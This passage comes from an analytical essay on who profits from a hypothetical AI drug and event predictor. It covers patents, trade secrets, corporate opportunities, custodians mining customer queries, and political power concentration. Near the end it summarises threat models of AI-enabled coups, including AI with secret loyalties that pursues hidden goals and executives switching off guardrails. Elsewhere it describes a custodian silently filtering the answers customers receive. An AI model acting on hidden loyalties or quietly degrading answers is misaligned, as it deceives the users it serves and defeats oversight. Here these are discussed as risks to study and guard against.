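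Naming the wrong inventor is also riskier in the United States, where anyone accused of infringing the patent can use the mistake as a defence. In Europe, usually only someone with a better claim to a patent can challenge who was entitled to it. If the true source was a predictor, there may be no such person, so a patent on the molecule might be safer in Europe. Ekpa (2026) argues in *The Legal Status of AI-Generated Biotech Inventions* that laws written for human inventors are poorly suited to settling who owns what an AI invents autonomously.

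### Hiding the predictor's part

An applicant could easily hide how little a human contributed. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. According to Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026), applicants have no general duty to disclose that they used AI, although they may have to if it is material to patentability. If an AI was the sole source of the idea, that seems material, but an examiner would rarely find out. Thaler lost because he was open about the AI's role. JD Supra reported that he maintained he had not contributed to the conception of either invention. If he had named himself as the inventor, the office would probably have had no reason to object.

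The truth is more likely to come out in court, where a company sued for copying the molecule could demand the custodian's records and question the named inventor under oath. If the predictor's log contained the exact structure a day before the chemist first drew it, the patent would be at risk of being invalidated.

The logs that could expose an employee's secret trades could also invalidate the custodian's most valuable patents, so its lawyers may prefer to keep fewer logs. But a buyer may pay more for a patent with good records. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that uncertainty about who conceived an AI-assisted invention is a separate risk that should lower its price. The law firm Novak Druce Carroll recommends that companies keep the relevant inputs and outputs, along with dated notes on what each person did. Browne Jacobson, another law firm, expects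 more disputes over who invented and owns AI-generated molecules as more of them reach clinical trials.

### What a prediction has to prove

Even with a human inventor, the custodian may have trouble patenting a molecule that nobody has made. US law requires the invention to have a practical use. For a drug, applicants usually show this with results from cells or animals, and they do not need a successful trial in people. The application must also describe the invention in enough detail to show that the inventor possessed it at the time of filing and to enable a skilled reader to make and use it.

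One molecule with a known structure is easy to describe. A claim to "any molecule that closes both routes" would be much more valuable, because rivals could not avoid it by changing a few atoms. But it describes a result and leaves others to find the molecules. Amgen, an American drug company, made a similar claim to antibodies that lower cholesterol. It described 26 by their amino-acid sequences but claimed every antibody that did the same job.

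In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen argued that scientists could find the antibodies it had claimed but not identified either by following its "roadmap" of generating antibodies and testing them, or by replacing some amino acids in a known antibody with similar ones. The U.S. Supreme Court called these methods little more than "research assignments" and held the patent claims invalid. The Court said that making scientists carry out painstaking experiments to see what worked was closer to "a hunting license" (quoted in Ropes & Gray, 2023).

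A custodian could use the predictor to avoid much of this difficulty. Amgen had 26 examples because it had to find each antibody in a laboratory. The custodian could list thousands of molecules, with a synthesis and a predicted effect for each, leaving readers less to discover. It could not simply tell readers to ask the predictor, because they would not have access to it.

The custodian would still have to convince the patent office that its predictions were credible. In 2005, in a case about a prostate-cancer treatment, the Federal Circuit warned against granting patents on "respectable guesses" about what might work. A probability of 0.9 is more than a guess when it comes from a predictor with a long public record, but a skilled reader would have little reason to believe the same number from a secret system. The predictor's explanation might help if a chemist could check its steps.

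US applicants may also include prophetic examples, which describe experiments that nobody has run. They must not present these as real results. By convention, they write them in the present or future tense and use the past tense only for experiments they carried out. A predictor could produce hundreds of such examples, with expected doses and effects, but the examples would support an application only if readers skilled in the field found them credible.

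The custodian may have to rely on them because laboratory work is slow. Infobae reports that Mithril needed almost 18 months to show in mice that its main treatment could work. In that study, seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones, but the researchers did not assign the treatment at random and tested the two groups months apart. If publicly available models are only six months behind, a custodian that waits even for evidence this weak could lose the molecule to someone else.

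### Filing first and filing often

Since 2013, the United States has generally awarded a patent to the first inventor to file, as Europe does. A chemist who independently made the molecule a week after the custodian filed would get no patent on it and would need the custodian's permission to sell it. Even a six-month lead in prediction can therefore give the custodian a 20-year patent, if the custodian files before the lead ends.

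The custodian can also file cheaply before the research is finished. A US provisional application holds a filing date for 12 months without examination, giving the custodian time to test the molecule and file a full application. The early date covers only what the provisional application properly described and enabled. Filing early uses up part of the patent's 20 years while the drug is still in trials, though the United States and the European Union can add up to five years to offset some of the delay.

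A custodian might try to patent every promising molecule in a field before anyone else could enter it. Writing the applications used to be a large part of the cost, but AI may soon do most of that work. At a conference covered in Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta said that in blind tests, experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted applications.

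The conception rule should make mass filing harder. The National Law Review's *Preexamination III* observes that AI can easily identify unclaimed areas and write text that looks like an invention, but that this resemblance does not amount to conception. The rule would be a weak barrier, though, if reading the AI's output counted as conception. A chemist who spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 molecules would finish in about 1,670 hours, less than a year of full-time work. How well patent law can stop a custodian from closing a field to others may therefore depend on whether courts treat a person who reads an AI's answer as the inventor of what it describes.

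Weak patent applications can still do harm. Examination often takes more than two years and a lawsuit can cost millions of dollars, so a small company may avoid a field full of pending claims that would not survive in court. The patent office also publishes most applications after 18 months, even those it later rejects. Once an application is published, other people generally cannot patent the molecules it discloses.

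### When secrecy pays better

The custodian could keep the molecule secret instead. US and European trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law does not require an inventor, so it protects an answer produced entirely by a machine. The protection has no fixed end, but it does not stop others from discovering the molecule independently or working it out from a product they have bought.

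Suppose the custodian could sell a product immediately, and let *s* be the chance that a patent on it would survive a challenge. A valid patent gives 20 years of exclusive sales. An invalid one gives none, because the application reveals the invention to everybody. If rivals would take *ℓ* years to make the discovery themselves, secrecy gives a longer period of exclusive sales on average when

$$\ell > 20s$$

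If the patent has a 50% chance of surviving, secrecy is better only if it would last more than ten years. If secrecy would last only six months, the patent is better unless its chance of surviving is below 2.5%.

Secrecy is an even worse choice for a drug, because the custodian's head start would be gone before the first sale, and any chemist could then analyse the pill to identify the drug. Secrecy makes more sense for a catalyst that never leaves the factory, or for a discovery that depends on experiments only the custodian has run. If someone else later patented a secret manufacturing process, US law would let the custodian keep using it, as long as commercial use had begun at least a year before the other person filed.

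Predicted failures are also worth keeping secret. If the predictor shows that 990 of the thousand candidates will not work, the custodian cannot patent that knowledge, but rivals without it may spend years testing those molecules. An insider could sell the list to a rival without leaving a public record, whereas a patent lists its inventors and filing date.

### Who owns the answer

In the United States, an invention initially belongs to its inventor, even if the inventor is an employee. Companies therefore have staff sign over their inventions in advance, and the wording of these agreements can determine who owns an invention. A Stanford researcher agreed "to assign" his inventions to the university, then later signed an agreement with a company that said he did "hereby assign" them. The courts treated the first agreement as a promise and the second as an immediate transfer, and Stanford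 lost at the Supreme Court in 2011.

Some states limit clauses that assign employees' inventions to their employer. California, for example, generally protects inventions that employees make in their own time without the employer's equipment or secrets. An employee who used the predictor could hardly rely on this exception. But a clause that covers only "inventions made by the employee" might not cover a molecule that no human invented. A custodian would do better to claim all outputs and everything its staff learn from them.

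For outside users, ownership depends mainly on the terms of use. A custodian could give customers full rights to the answers, or ask for a royalty or a licence to whatever they discover. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". The Information reported that at Davos she gave the example of OpenAI taking a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology.

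Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of its ordinary users' discoveries. Kevin Weil, also of OpenAI, replied that Friar had meant possible agreements with large organisations. He said that OpenAI was not yet making such agreements and that any future deal would not affect individual users (The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*). On February 3, Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might invest in discoveries too expensive for customers to fund alone, though he also said this was "not something we're doing now" (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*).

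A royalty that both sides agree on beforehand is an ordinary price, not self-dealing. But a custodian with the only good predictor could demand a very large one. The customer could refuse and wait six months for a rival's model to catch up, but someone else might patent the molecule in the meantime. First-to-file rules therefore strengthen the custodian's bargaining position even if it files no patents itself.

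The custodian could also keep the best discoveries for itself and sell access to the AI for everything else. Anthropic now develops drugs as well as selling AI to drug companies. When it announced its drug programme, it said it would work on neglected diseases that drug companies would not pursue, which should limit the conflict with its customers. R&D World reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of the programme's leaders, did not say what Anthropic would do with promising drug candidates.

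### Credit for an enzyme

A dispute that began in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace the origin of an AI's discovery. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system has repeating stretches of DNA like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. It is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

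Anthropic's scientists gave the AI five examples of such enzymes and told it to look for interesting new ones. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, then narrowed them to 20. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, one agent noticed the repeats beside an enzyme's gene and filed a report for human review. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system (The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*).

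Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper with Claude. The New York Times reviewed his messages and other records, which seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

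Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic had suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior experts. Another biologist said many people in the field already knew about the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

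Both groups may well have found the system independently. An outsider could judge this much better with the exact prompts, the agents' records and the training data, but Anthropic controls all three. Similarly, if a customer suspected a predictor's custodian of using a confidential question, the custodian would control the records that would help an outsider judge.

The facts behind the argument over credit could also matter for a patent. A company wants to say in its publicity that its AI worked almost alone, but a US patent requires a human who conceived the invention. "High-level direction" sounds a lot like the general research plan that the USPTO considers insufficient. If Mestre and Finkelstein are right that people guided the search closely, Anthropic would find a patent easier to defend.

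A company that Mestre once advised filed a patent application in 2023 that covers several of these enzymes and names him as a co-inventor. Because the application is public, it can count against later claims to the same enzymes, unlike his private drafts. Scripps News reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic's announcement. Someone who knew about the announcement in advance could have profited from the fall without a patent, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

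### Publishing to keep others out

A custodian that does not want anyone to own the molecule can publish it, which is called defensive publication. Patent offices compare each application with the prior art, meaning everything already public, and reject claims to things that are not new. Publishing also limits the custodian's own ability to patent the molecule. In the United States, inventors have one year after publishing to file an application, but in Europe they normally lose the right at once.

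The publication must give a skilled chemist enough information to make the molecule, but it does not have to prove that the molecule works. The Federal Circuit said this in the same 2005 case in which it warned about "respectable guesses". A prediction can therefore block a patent even when it is too weak to support one. A custodian could publish thousands of molecules with a synthesis for each, which might also make close variations too obvious to patent. But people must be able to find the information, so a billion structures in an unsearchable file might not count as published.

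Defensive publication cannot defeat an earlier patent application. Because applications usually stay secret for 18 months, the custodian might publish the molecule and only later learn that the employee's brother had already filed. Publication also does not prevent patents on later improvements, such as a new use for the molecule, a more stable crystal form or a cheaper way of making it. Insiders with access to the predictor would be the best placed to find these improvements. They could publish the molecule and then patent the only version stable enough to store and sell.

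Publishing a molecule can also leave it unused, because a company may not pay for expensive trials if competitors can copy the drug as soon as regulators approve it. US law reduces this problem by generally preventing generic manufacturers from relying on the original company's trial data for five years after approval, even if the drug has no patent. That period is much shorter than a patent's term, and may be too short to justify the trials for a drug that few patients need.

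## Startups, outside investments and competition with users

An insider who wants long-term income from the better molecule needs a company to develop it. She could resign and found one, or pass the molecule to a company in which she already owns shares. The custodian itself could also develop the drug, competing with the drug makers that pay to use the predictor.

### Business chances that belong to the company

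A corporate opportunity is a business chance that belongs to a company and that its directors or officers may not take for themselves. In the leading case, *Guth v. Loft*, Charles Guth was president of Loft, which sold sweets and soft drinks in its own shops. In 1931 he used a separate company to acquire the formula and trademark of Pepsi-Cola, whose maker had gone bankrupt. He then built the business with Loft's money and staff. In 1939 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an order that gave his Pepsi shares to Loft.

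Under the court's test, an opportunity belongs to the company if the company can afford it, it fits the company's line of business, the company has an interest in it or a reasonable expectation of getting it, and taking it would set the director's interests against the company's.

The same court ruled for the director in *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996). Robert Broz sat on the board of Cellular Information Systems and owned a separate mobile-phone company. A broker offered Broz's company a licence for part of rural Michigan. Cellular Information Systems had recently been through bankruptcy and was selling licences, and its chief executive told Broz that it did not want this one. The court let Broz keep the licence. It said that a director does not have to present an opportunity formally to the board, but that doing so gives him a "safe harbor".

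Suppose the custodian's head of research sees the better molecule and founds a company to develop it without telling anyone. He is in much the same position as Guth, because he found the molecule with a machine the custodian paid for. If the custodian has only ever sold forecasts, he could argue, as Broz did, that it had neither the money nor the wish to develop a drug. But this defence looks weak, because the custodian could have licensed the molecule to a drug maker without paying for a trial. If he lost, he might have to hand over his shares in the new company, including any rise in their value.

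### Permission in advance

Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's corporation law has let a company give up its claim to "specified classes or categories of business opportunities", in its charter or by a board decision. Startup investors wanted this because they often sit on the boards of several similar companies and would otherwise risk a lawsuit whenever they backed another one. Gabriel Rauterberg and Eric Talley, in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* (2017), found that more than a thousand public companies had disclosed such waivers.

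A waiver is riskier for a predictor's custodian than for most companies. A software firm that gives up its claim to property deals knows roughly what it is losing. But if a custodian gave up its claim to "drug candidates that it does not intend to develop", the predictor could produce thousands of them the following year, and the directors who approved the waiver could divide them among their own companies.

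A waiver can also weaken other legal claims. Alarm.com, a home-security company, had a waiver that allowed its investor ABS Capital to back competitors. When ABS did so, Alarm.com sued it for misusing trade secrets that ABS's representatives had learned on Alarm.com's board. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2018. Alarm.com had mainly shown that ABS knew its secrets and then invested in a rival, and everybody had reason to expect such investments because of the waiver.

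Anthropic is a Delaware company, so the same law applies to it. A waiver in its charter would appear among the five charter and bylaw documents it filed when it applied to list its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists these documents with the other exhibits. Anthropic's board could also adopt a waiver by resolution. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with financially disinterested trustees can elect most of the directors, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The trustees' independence would help only if the directors they chose also had no interest in the waiver.

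### One molecule in an employee's memory

The corporate-opportunity rule mainly concerns directors and officers. An ordinary employee owes her employer loyalty while she works there, but once she leaves she can usually compete with it. In California, where many AI companies are based, a contract that forbids this is void, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 this rule has applied even if she signed the contract in another state.

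Trade-secret law still applies after the employee leaves, even if she takes no files with her. A typical drug's structure fits on one line of text, so she could memorise the molecule. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), Washington State's Supreme Court held that it makes no difference whether a former employee takes a secret on paper or in memory. However, the custodian could not easily keep her out of a new job, because US federal law allows a court to restrict her employment only on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, not just on what she knows.

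A single molecule is one of the easier secrets to protect. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, point out that a company has to identify its trade secret precisely, and the AI's custodian could do that by drawing the molecule's structure. The custodian would have much more trouble if a former employee remembered only that one family of molecules looked promising and another did not. She could call that general experience, even though it might save her new company a year of work.

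The custodian also has to prove that she used the secret. It could show from its query log that she saw the structure on a certain day. But if publicly available models are six months behind, she could wait six months, ask one of them for molecules that close both routes, and keep the answer as evidence that she got the idea there. She would risk somebody else finding the molecule first. If anyone could get the molecule from a public model by then, a court might decide it was no longer a secret.

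Senior people have less freedom after resigning. In *Canadian Aero Service v. O'Malley* (1973), two executives had been trying to win their employer a contract to map part of Guyana. They resigned, founded their own company and won the contract themselves. Canada's Supreme Court held them liable. A research director who left a Canadian custodian to develop the molecule could face the same claim, even without proof that he had taken a document.

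Companies can make leaving less attractive without a non-compete clause. Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees will lose a special class of voting stock if they join a competitor. But that stock has no economic rights, so an employee who expects to get rich from a competing startup would give up only voting power.

### Leaders with shares in other companies

A leader can profit from a startup without resigning. Suppose she owns a fraction *a* of the startup and a fraction *b* of the custodian, and gives the startup a finding that the custodian could have sold for *D* dollars. Her wealth changes by

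$$(a-b)\,D$$

If she owns 10% of the startup and 1% of the custodian, sending a finding worth $50 million to the startup makes her $4.5 million richer, after a $500,000 loss on her custodian shares. If the custodian is a nonprofit, *b* is zero, so any holding in the startup gives her a reason to favour it. A leader's lack of equity in an organisation can therefore make her less disinterested if she has investments elsewhere, although people sometimes treat it as a sign of disinterest.

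Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He did have stakes in many other companies, and journalists have asked whether OpenAI's business benefits them. In June 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was discussing a large purchase of electricity from Helion, a fusion company that Altman chaired and in which he had invested $375 million. Altman had stepped back from those talks, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said Altman had been open with the board about his investments. A month earlier, OpenAI had agreed to a partnership with Reddit, in which Altman also owned shares. OpenAI disclosed his stake in its announcement and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent board had approved it.

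None of this shows that Altman favoured either company, and large contracts for power or data are fairly easy for a board to review. With a predictor, a leader could do much smaller favours, such as letting a startup ask its questions a month before its rivals, or mentioning over dinner that one of two enzymes was not worth testing. The board would have no contract to review, though a single remark might bring the startup years of success.

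Directors with jobs elsewhere face a similar conflict. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board and on its safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust elected him as a director (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Suppose Anthropic had owned a predictor in July 2026 that had forecast the failure of Novartis's drug del-desiran. If Narasimhan had seen the forecast, he would have owed Anthropic confidentiality, while Novartis's shareholders would have wanted him to act on it. A rival drug maker might also wonder whether he could find out what its chemists had been asking Anthropic's AI. There is no evidence that he has received information of this kind, and his experience is obviously useful to a company that sells AI to drug makers.

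A custodian's financial backers could want early findings too. Rijo reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips, and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns the drug developer Isomorphic Labs. If Anthropic had a predictor and was short of money, it could offer Google early access for Isomorphic at little cost. The published contracts concern chips and finance and are not evidence of such an arrangement, though Anthropic has blacked out large parts of them.

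### Anthropic's move into drug development

The custodian can also compete openly with its customers. When Anthropic connected Claude to biomedical databases and laboratory software in October 2025, an executive said the company was focused on building tools for researchers, according to HotNews.ro's *Un mare jucător din AI își adaptează chatbotul pentru a-l face util*. Anthropic said the drugmaker Novo Nordisk had used its AI to cut the time needed for trial documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

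Within a year Anthropic was working on its own drugs. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a startup that had been operating in secret, for a reported $400 million in stock, and in July it bought Mithril Medicine. It announced its drug-discovery efforts in October, one day after filing to go public. OpenAI has bought a platform for coordinating drug programmes. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, also reports that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova predicts a leading AI lab will buy an entire drug company in 2027.

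Anthropic has also built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, though a spokesperson told Reuters that it was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic's customers include Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk and Roche's Genentech. Business Standard, which carried the Reuters report, says these companies may worry about Anthropic learning from their drug programmes, even though it walls off their data. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, replied that it was not competing with companies whose business is bringing drugs to market. He said that, partly because of such concerns, Anthropic was running no clinical trials for now and was working on needs the industry would not address.

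Those limits could change. *Anthropic купила стартап из одного человека, который разрабатывает лекарства с помощью ИИ* (2026) reports that Anthropic hopes one of Mithril's treatments can enter human trials in late 2028. Anthropic could license the treatment to another company, but if it ran the trial itself, it would be doing what Kauderer-Abrams had ruled out for the time being. Some neglected diseases would also become profitable to treat if AI made drug development much cheaper, because companies neglect a disease when they expect a drug for it to cost more than it earns. Anthropic now has public shareholders to satisfy, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* describes medicine as part of its plan for growth and profit.

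Anthropic is also collaborating with six organisations that develop drugs, and Infobae reports that this helps it assess its models' strengths and weaknesses. In practice, knowing where Claude makes mistakes can be hard to separate from knowing about a partner's research, such as which protein it is targeting. At Mithril, for example, Claude mistakenly asked an outside laboratory for too little material in each tube. To understand that error, somebody has to know how much the experiment needed, and so something about the experiment. Anthropic now owns Mithril, but it doesn't own its other partners.

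### Learning from what customers ask

Two law students, Dinneen (a former data scientist) and Vagle, use the term "replacement through knowledge acquisition" to describe how an AI company could learn from its customers' use of its models and then compete with those customers. They say it is unclear whether any AI company does this now, but they argue that the incentive is strong because investors expect enormous growth, which will require new data and new markets.

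To see how much a single question can reveal, suppose the custodian thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain drug maker is working on a protein called X. If the company is working on it, there is a 50% chance that it will ask the predictor a detailed question about X this year. If it is not, the chance is only 0.5%. Once the question arrives, the probability that the company is working on X rises to

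$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.005} \approx 0.67$$

If a second question is equally informative and independent of the first, the probability rises to more than 99%. Dinneen and Vagle add that an AI company could combine questions from many employees and learn more about their employer than any one of them knows.

Bengio's design keeps no memory between queries, but the custodian could log users' questions, let its scientists read them, or use them to choose training data for the next version. Dinneen and Vagle think the practice would become harder to detect if models learned continually from each conversation, because the AI company would no longer need to store what its customers wrote.

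Customers rely mainly on their contracts. OpenAI promises business customers that it will not use their content to develop or improve its services without their agreement, and Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on their content. Dinneen and Vagle find gaps in both. The contracts define content as the customer's inputs and the model's outputs, which might leave out summaries or usage patterns the AI company derives from them. Anthropic's promise covers training but does not clearly cover other uses, such as building tests for a new model. A ban on training also does not clearly stop a scientist at the company from reading a customer's question and getting an idea from it. Dinneen and Vagle suggest that contracts instead list what the AI company may do with the information and forbid everything else.

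A large drug maker might get such a contract, but a small one that depends on the best model may have to accept whatever terms it is offered. In August 2026, Anthropic did not offer Fable 5 to organisations that required it to keep none of their data. Anthropic says that it retains the data for safety work and does not train on it. Some customers seem to object, since the newsletter thezvi mentions Fable's data retention among Anthropic's difficulties in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter, so their displeasure did not do it serious harm.

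Trade-secret law is weak here, as it is against the employee who remembers only which molecules looked promising. Much of what a custodian could learn from a million user questions is spread across them, and no single piece may qualify as a trade secret. If the custodian trained a model on the questions, removing what the model had learned would also be difficult. A judge could order the custodian to delete the whole model but would probably find that excessive, and might be able to impose royalties instead.

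US antitrust law offers users even less protection. As Dinneen and Vagle explain, a company with market power may generally demand its customers' data as a condition of access, because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids shutting out rivals but not exploiting customers. If the company later enters a customer's market, it adds a competitor, which courts usually welcome. The customer would have a case only if the company threatened to monopolise that market.

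The European Union treats a company's use of its users' private data to compete with them as an offence in itself. Its regulators accused Amazon of using sellers' private sales data to decide what to sell itself. Amazon promised to stop, and the EU later banned the practice in its Digital Markets Act. However, the European Commission has left AI services off the list of services that the act regulates.

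### When competition becomes self-dealing

Suppliers often compete with the businesses they supply. A supermarket that sells a brand of coffee may also sell its own, usually for less, and shoppers benefit. A custodian that finds a better drug through its own questions and experiments deprives its customers only of the chance to find it first. Patients need the drug regardless of who makes it. If no drug company would have developed Mithril's treatments for rare childhood diseases, Anthropic's customers lose nothing when it enters the market. Dinneen and Vagle accept that competition from AI companies might benefit society enough to justify the losses of the companies they replace, and that early regulation could hold back useful work.

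This is a good argument for letting custodians develop drugs, but it doesn't justify using information that customers supplied for another purpose. Self-dealing requires a position of trust, which an ordinary supplier doesn't have. A custodian takes on that position when it promises to keep customers' questions confidential, and it abuses their trust if it lets its own drug team see them. Its leaders also abuse a position of trust if they privately own the company that enters the market. Even a drug found without customers' data could be a problem if a nonprofit with a duty to the public kept the price high to enrich the people who run the nonprofit.

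US telephone law offers a precedent for a stricter rule. Phone companies inevitably learn about their customers from carrying their calls, but they may not use that knowledge for their own marketing or other businesses without the customers' consent. Dinneen and Vagle suggest a similar duty for AI companies, along with outside audits of training data and fixed damages for violations. They would also shield customers from antitrust charges for comparing the data protections each has negotiated, since at present only the AI company knows who got the best terms.

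A duty of confidence would not stop the custodian from giving its customers worse answers. Suppose a drug maker asks which molecule would close both routes, and the custodian is already developing the one that the predictor ranks first. The custodian could add a filter that removes this molecule, so that the customer gets the second-best one. The customer couldn't tell, because it doesn't already know the answer. But since Bengio's design should answer the same question the same way every time, an auditor could ask the same question from a customer's account and from an account on the custodian's drug team. If both accounts were supposed to reach the same version of the predictor and the answers differed, the custodian would have to explain why.

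## Political advantage and the concentration of power

A custodian can use its control over the quality of the AI's answers to help politicians as well as to harm drug makers. If the custodian's head privately warns a minister about the failing drug and nobody trades on the warning, insider-trading law doesn't apply, but the minister owes the custodian a favour.

Power concentration is a shift of economic or political control to a group small enough to escape ordinary checks. Exclusive access to the AI's predictions could contribute to it directly, through favours and political planning, or indirectly, through the money insiders make from trades and patents.

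### Using forecasts in politics

Suppose a government predictor gives a 90% chance that the country's largest bank will fail next spring, and the prime minister can choose the date of the next election. His advisers think he has a 60% chance of winning while the bank is sound and a 30% chance once it has failed. If he waits until summer, his overall chance is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33, so he gains 27 percentage points by calling the election now. This works only while voters don't know about the forecast, much as Hirshleifer's speculator can profit only from people who haven't heard about the harvest. Keeping the forecast secret also denies savers a warning they could have used.

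A private custodian can choose when to publish a forecast, even though it cannot call an election. It could announce the bank forecast a week before the vote if it disliked the government, or a week after if it supported the government. The forecast would be equally accurate on either date, so outsiders could show that the custodian had held it back only if they knew when the predictor first produced it.

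A head of state could use a predictor to look for weak points in the law. His lawyers might write fifty versions of an emergency order and ask it how likely the courts are to uphold each one. Lawyers already make such guesses, but a predictor could compare far more versions and might be right more often. Legislators with access to the predictor could use the same method to find the gaps first and close them.

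Forecasts also make convenient favours because they cost the custodian almost nothing and can be passed on in conversation, without leaving a record of payment. The custodian can also withhold them. A senator who proposed strict rules for the custodian might wait weeks for an answer about flooding in her state, and would have trouble proving that the delay was deliberate.

The custodian could also use the predictor on its own regulators, by asking how each legislator would vote on a bill and which amendment would change the most votes. This would help it more in blocking laws than in passing them. A US federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. To stop such a bill, the custodian would need only 41 senators, and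 the predictor could show which were easiest to persuade.

Political outcomes are harder to forecast than the result of a drug trial. They often depend on private conversations that are not in any training data, and people may change their plans when they learn of a forecast. Most of the useful questions are also conditional, such as what voters will do if the bank fails first, and AI forecasters have been weaker at conditional questions. The prime minister's 27 points depend on two such estimates, and if his advisers are wrong about either, calling an early election could be a mistake.

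### Who gets the most capable AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could get much better AI than everyone else and use it to take over a country. The paper is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy.

They argue first that these abilities would help someone seize power. If everybody had them, different groups could keep one another in check, but Davidson and his co-authors expect access to become very unequal, both among AI projects and within each one.

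They expect fewer projects to remain at the frontier. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. The first project whose AI can do AI research might quickly pull far ahead. Governments might also merge projects to keep the technology away from terrorists and rival states. The leading project could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. It would probably never release its most dangerous capabilities and would delay releasing the others.

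Within a project, a few executives or officials could get better access than their colleagues. Many employees of AI companies can now use powerful models with few restrictions. As the models become more dangerous, companies will probably limit what staff can do with them, but a chief executive could demand an exemption by arguing that it would make him more productive, and a head of state could cite national security. If AI also replaced the researchers, fewer people would need access, and fewer would notice how the leaders were using theirs. The leaders could even hide how capable the AI was, because when Forethought published the report, nothing required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

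Competition does much more to keep power from concentrating in one company than to keep it from concentrating in a few people within each company. If ten companies had equally good predictors but only the chief executive of each could question them freely, ten people would still have foresight that the public lacked. They might check one another's ambitions, but each could still trade on what they learned.

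### What a predictor could not do

Most of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes need AI that acts, or machines that do the work of people:

| Route to power | What it needs besides answers |
|---|---|
| Soldiers replaced by AI that obeys one leader | Military robots and AI to control them |
| AI with a secret loyalty to one person | AI that pursues hidden goals |
| Taking over military systems by hacking | Cyber attacks on many systems at once |
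| Secretly building a private army | Weapons, factories and AI labour |
| Officials replaced by obedient AI | AI labour throughout the government |
| Winning elections and using gaps in the law | People willing to carry out the plan |

Only the last route would work with prediction alone. Two of Forethought's reasons for expecting access to concentrate also depend on AI labour. If a project's AI only answers questions, people still have to run the experiments. The project therefore cannot race ahead by automating its research, and the people running the experiments would know what the predictor can do.

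The distinction between answering and acting is not absolute. Someone could ask a predictor which input would break into a certain program, and the answer would provide most of what a cyber attack requires. The guardrail in Bengio's design should block that answer, but an executive might have the authority to turn the guardrail off, though he would then need someone to carry out the attack.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson discusses executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time. The leader usually faces a long struggle with his opponents, and controlling powerful AI while keeping it from them could give him a considerable advantage. A predictor could provide some of that advantage. But Davidson expects leaders to use obedient AI to replace officials who might refuse their orders. A leader with only a predictor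 would still depend on those officials and on human soldiers, any of whom could refuse or warn the public.

A trusted predictor might affect a military coup by forecasting its outcome. Davidson describes a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing them that the coup has already won. This is why plotters often capture radio stations first. If the theory is right, a forecast could have the same effect as a broadcast. Either forecast, that the coup will succeed or that it will fail, might come true if enough soldiers believed it. The predictor's record of accuracy would then not protect against a custodian who chose which forecast to publish.

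### Project Glasswing

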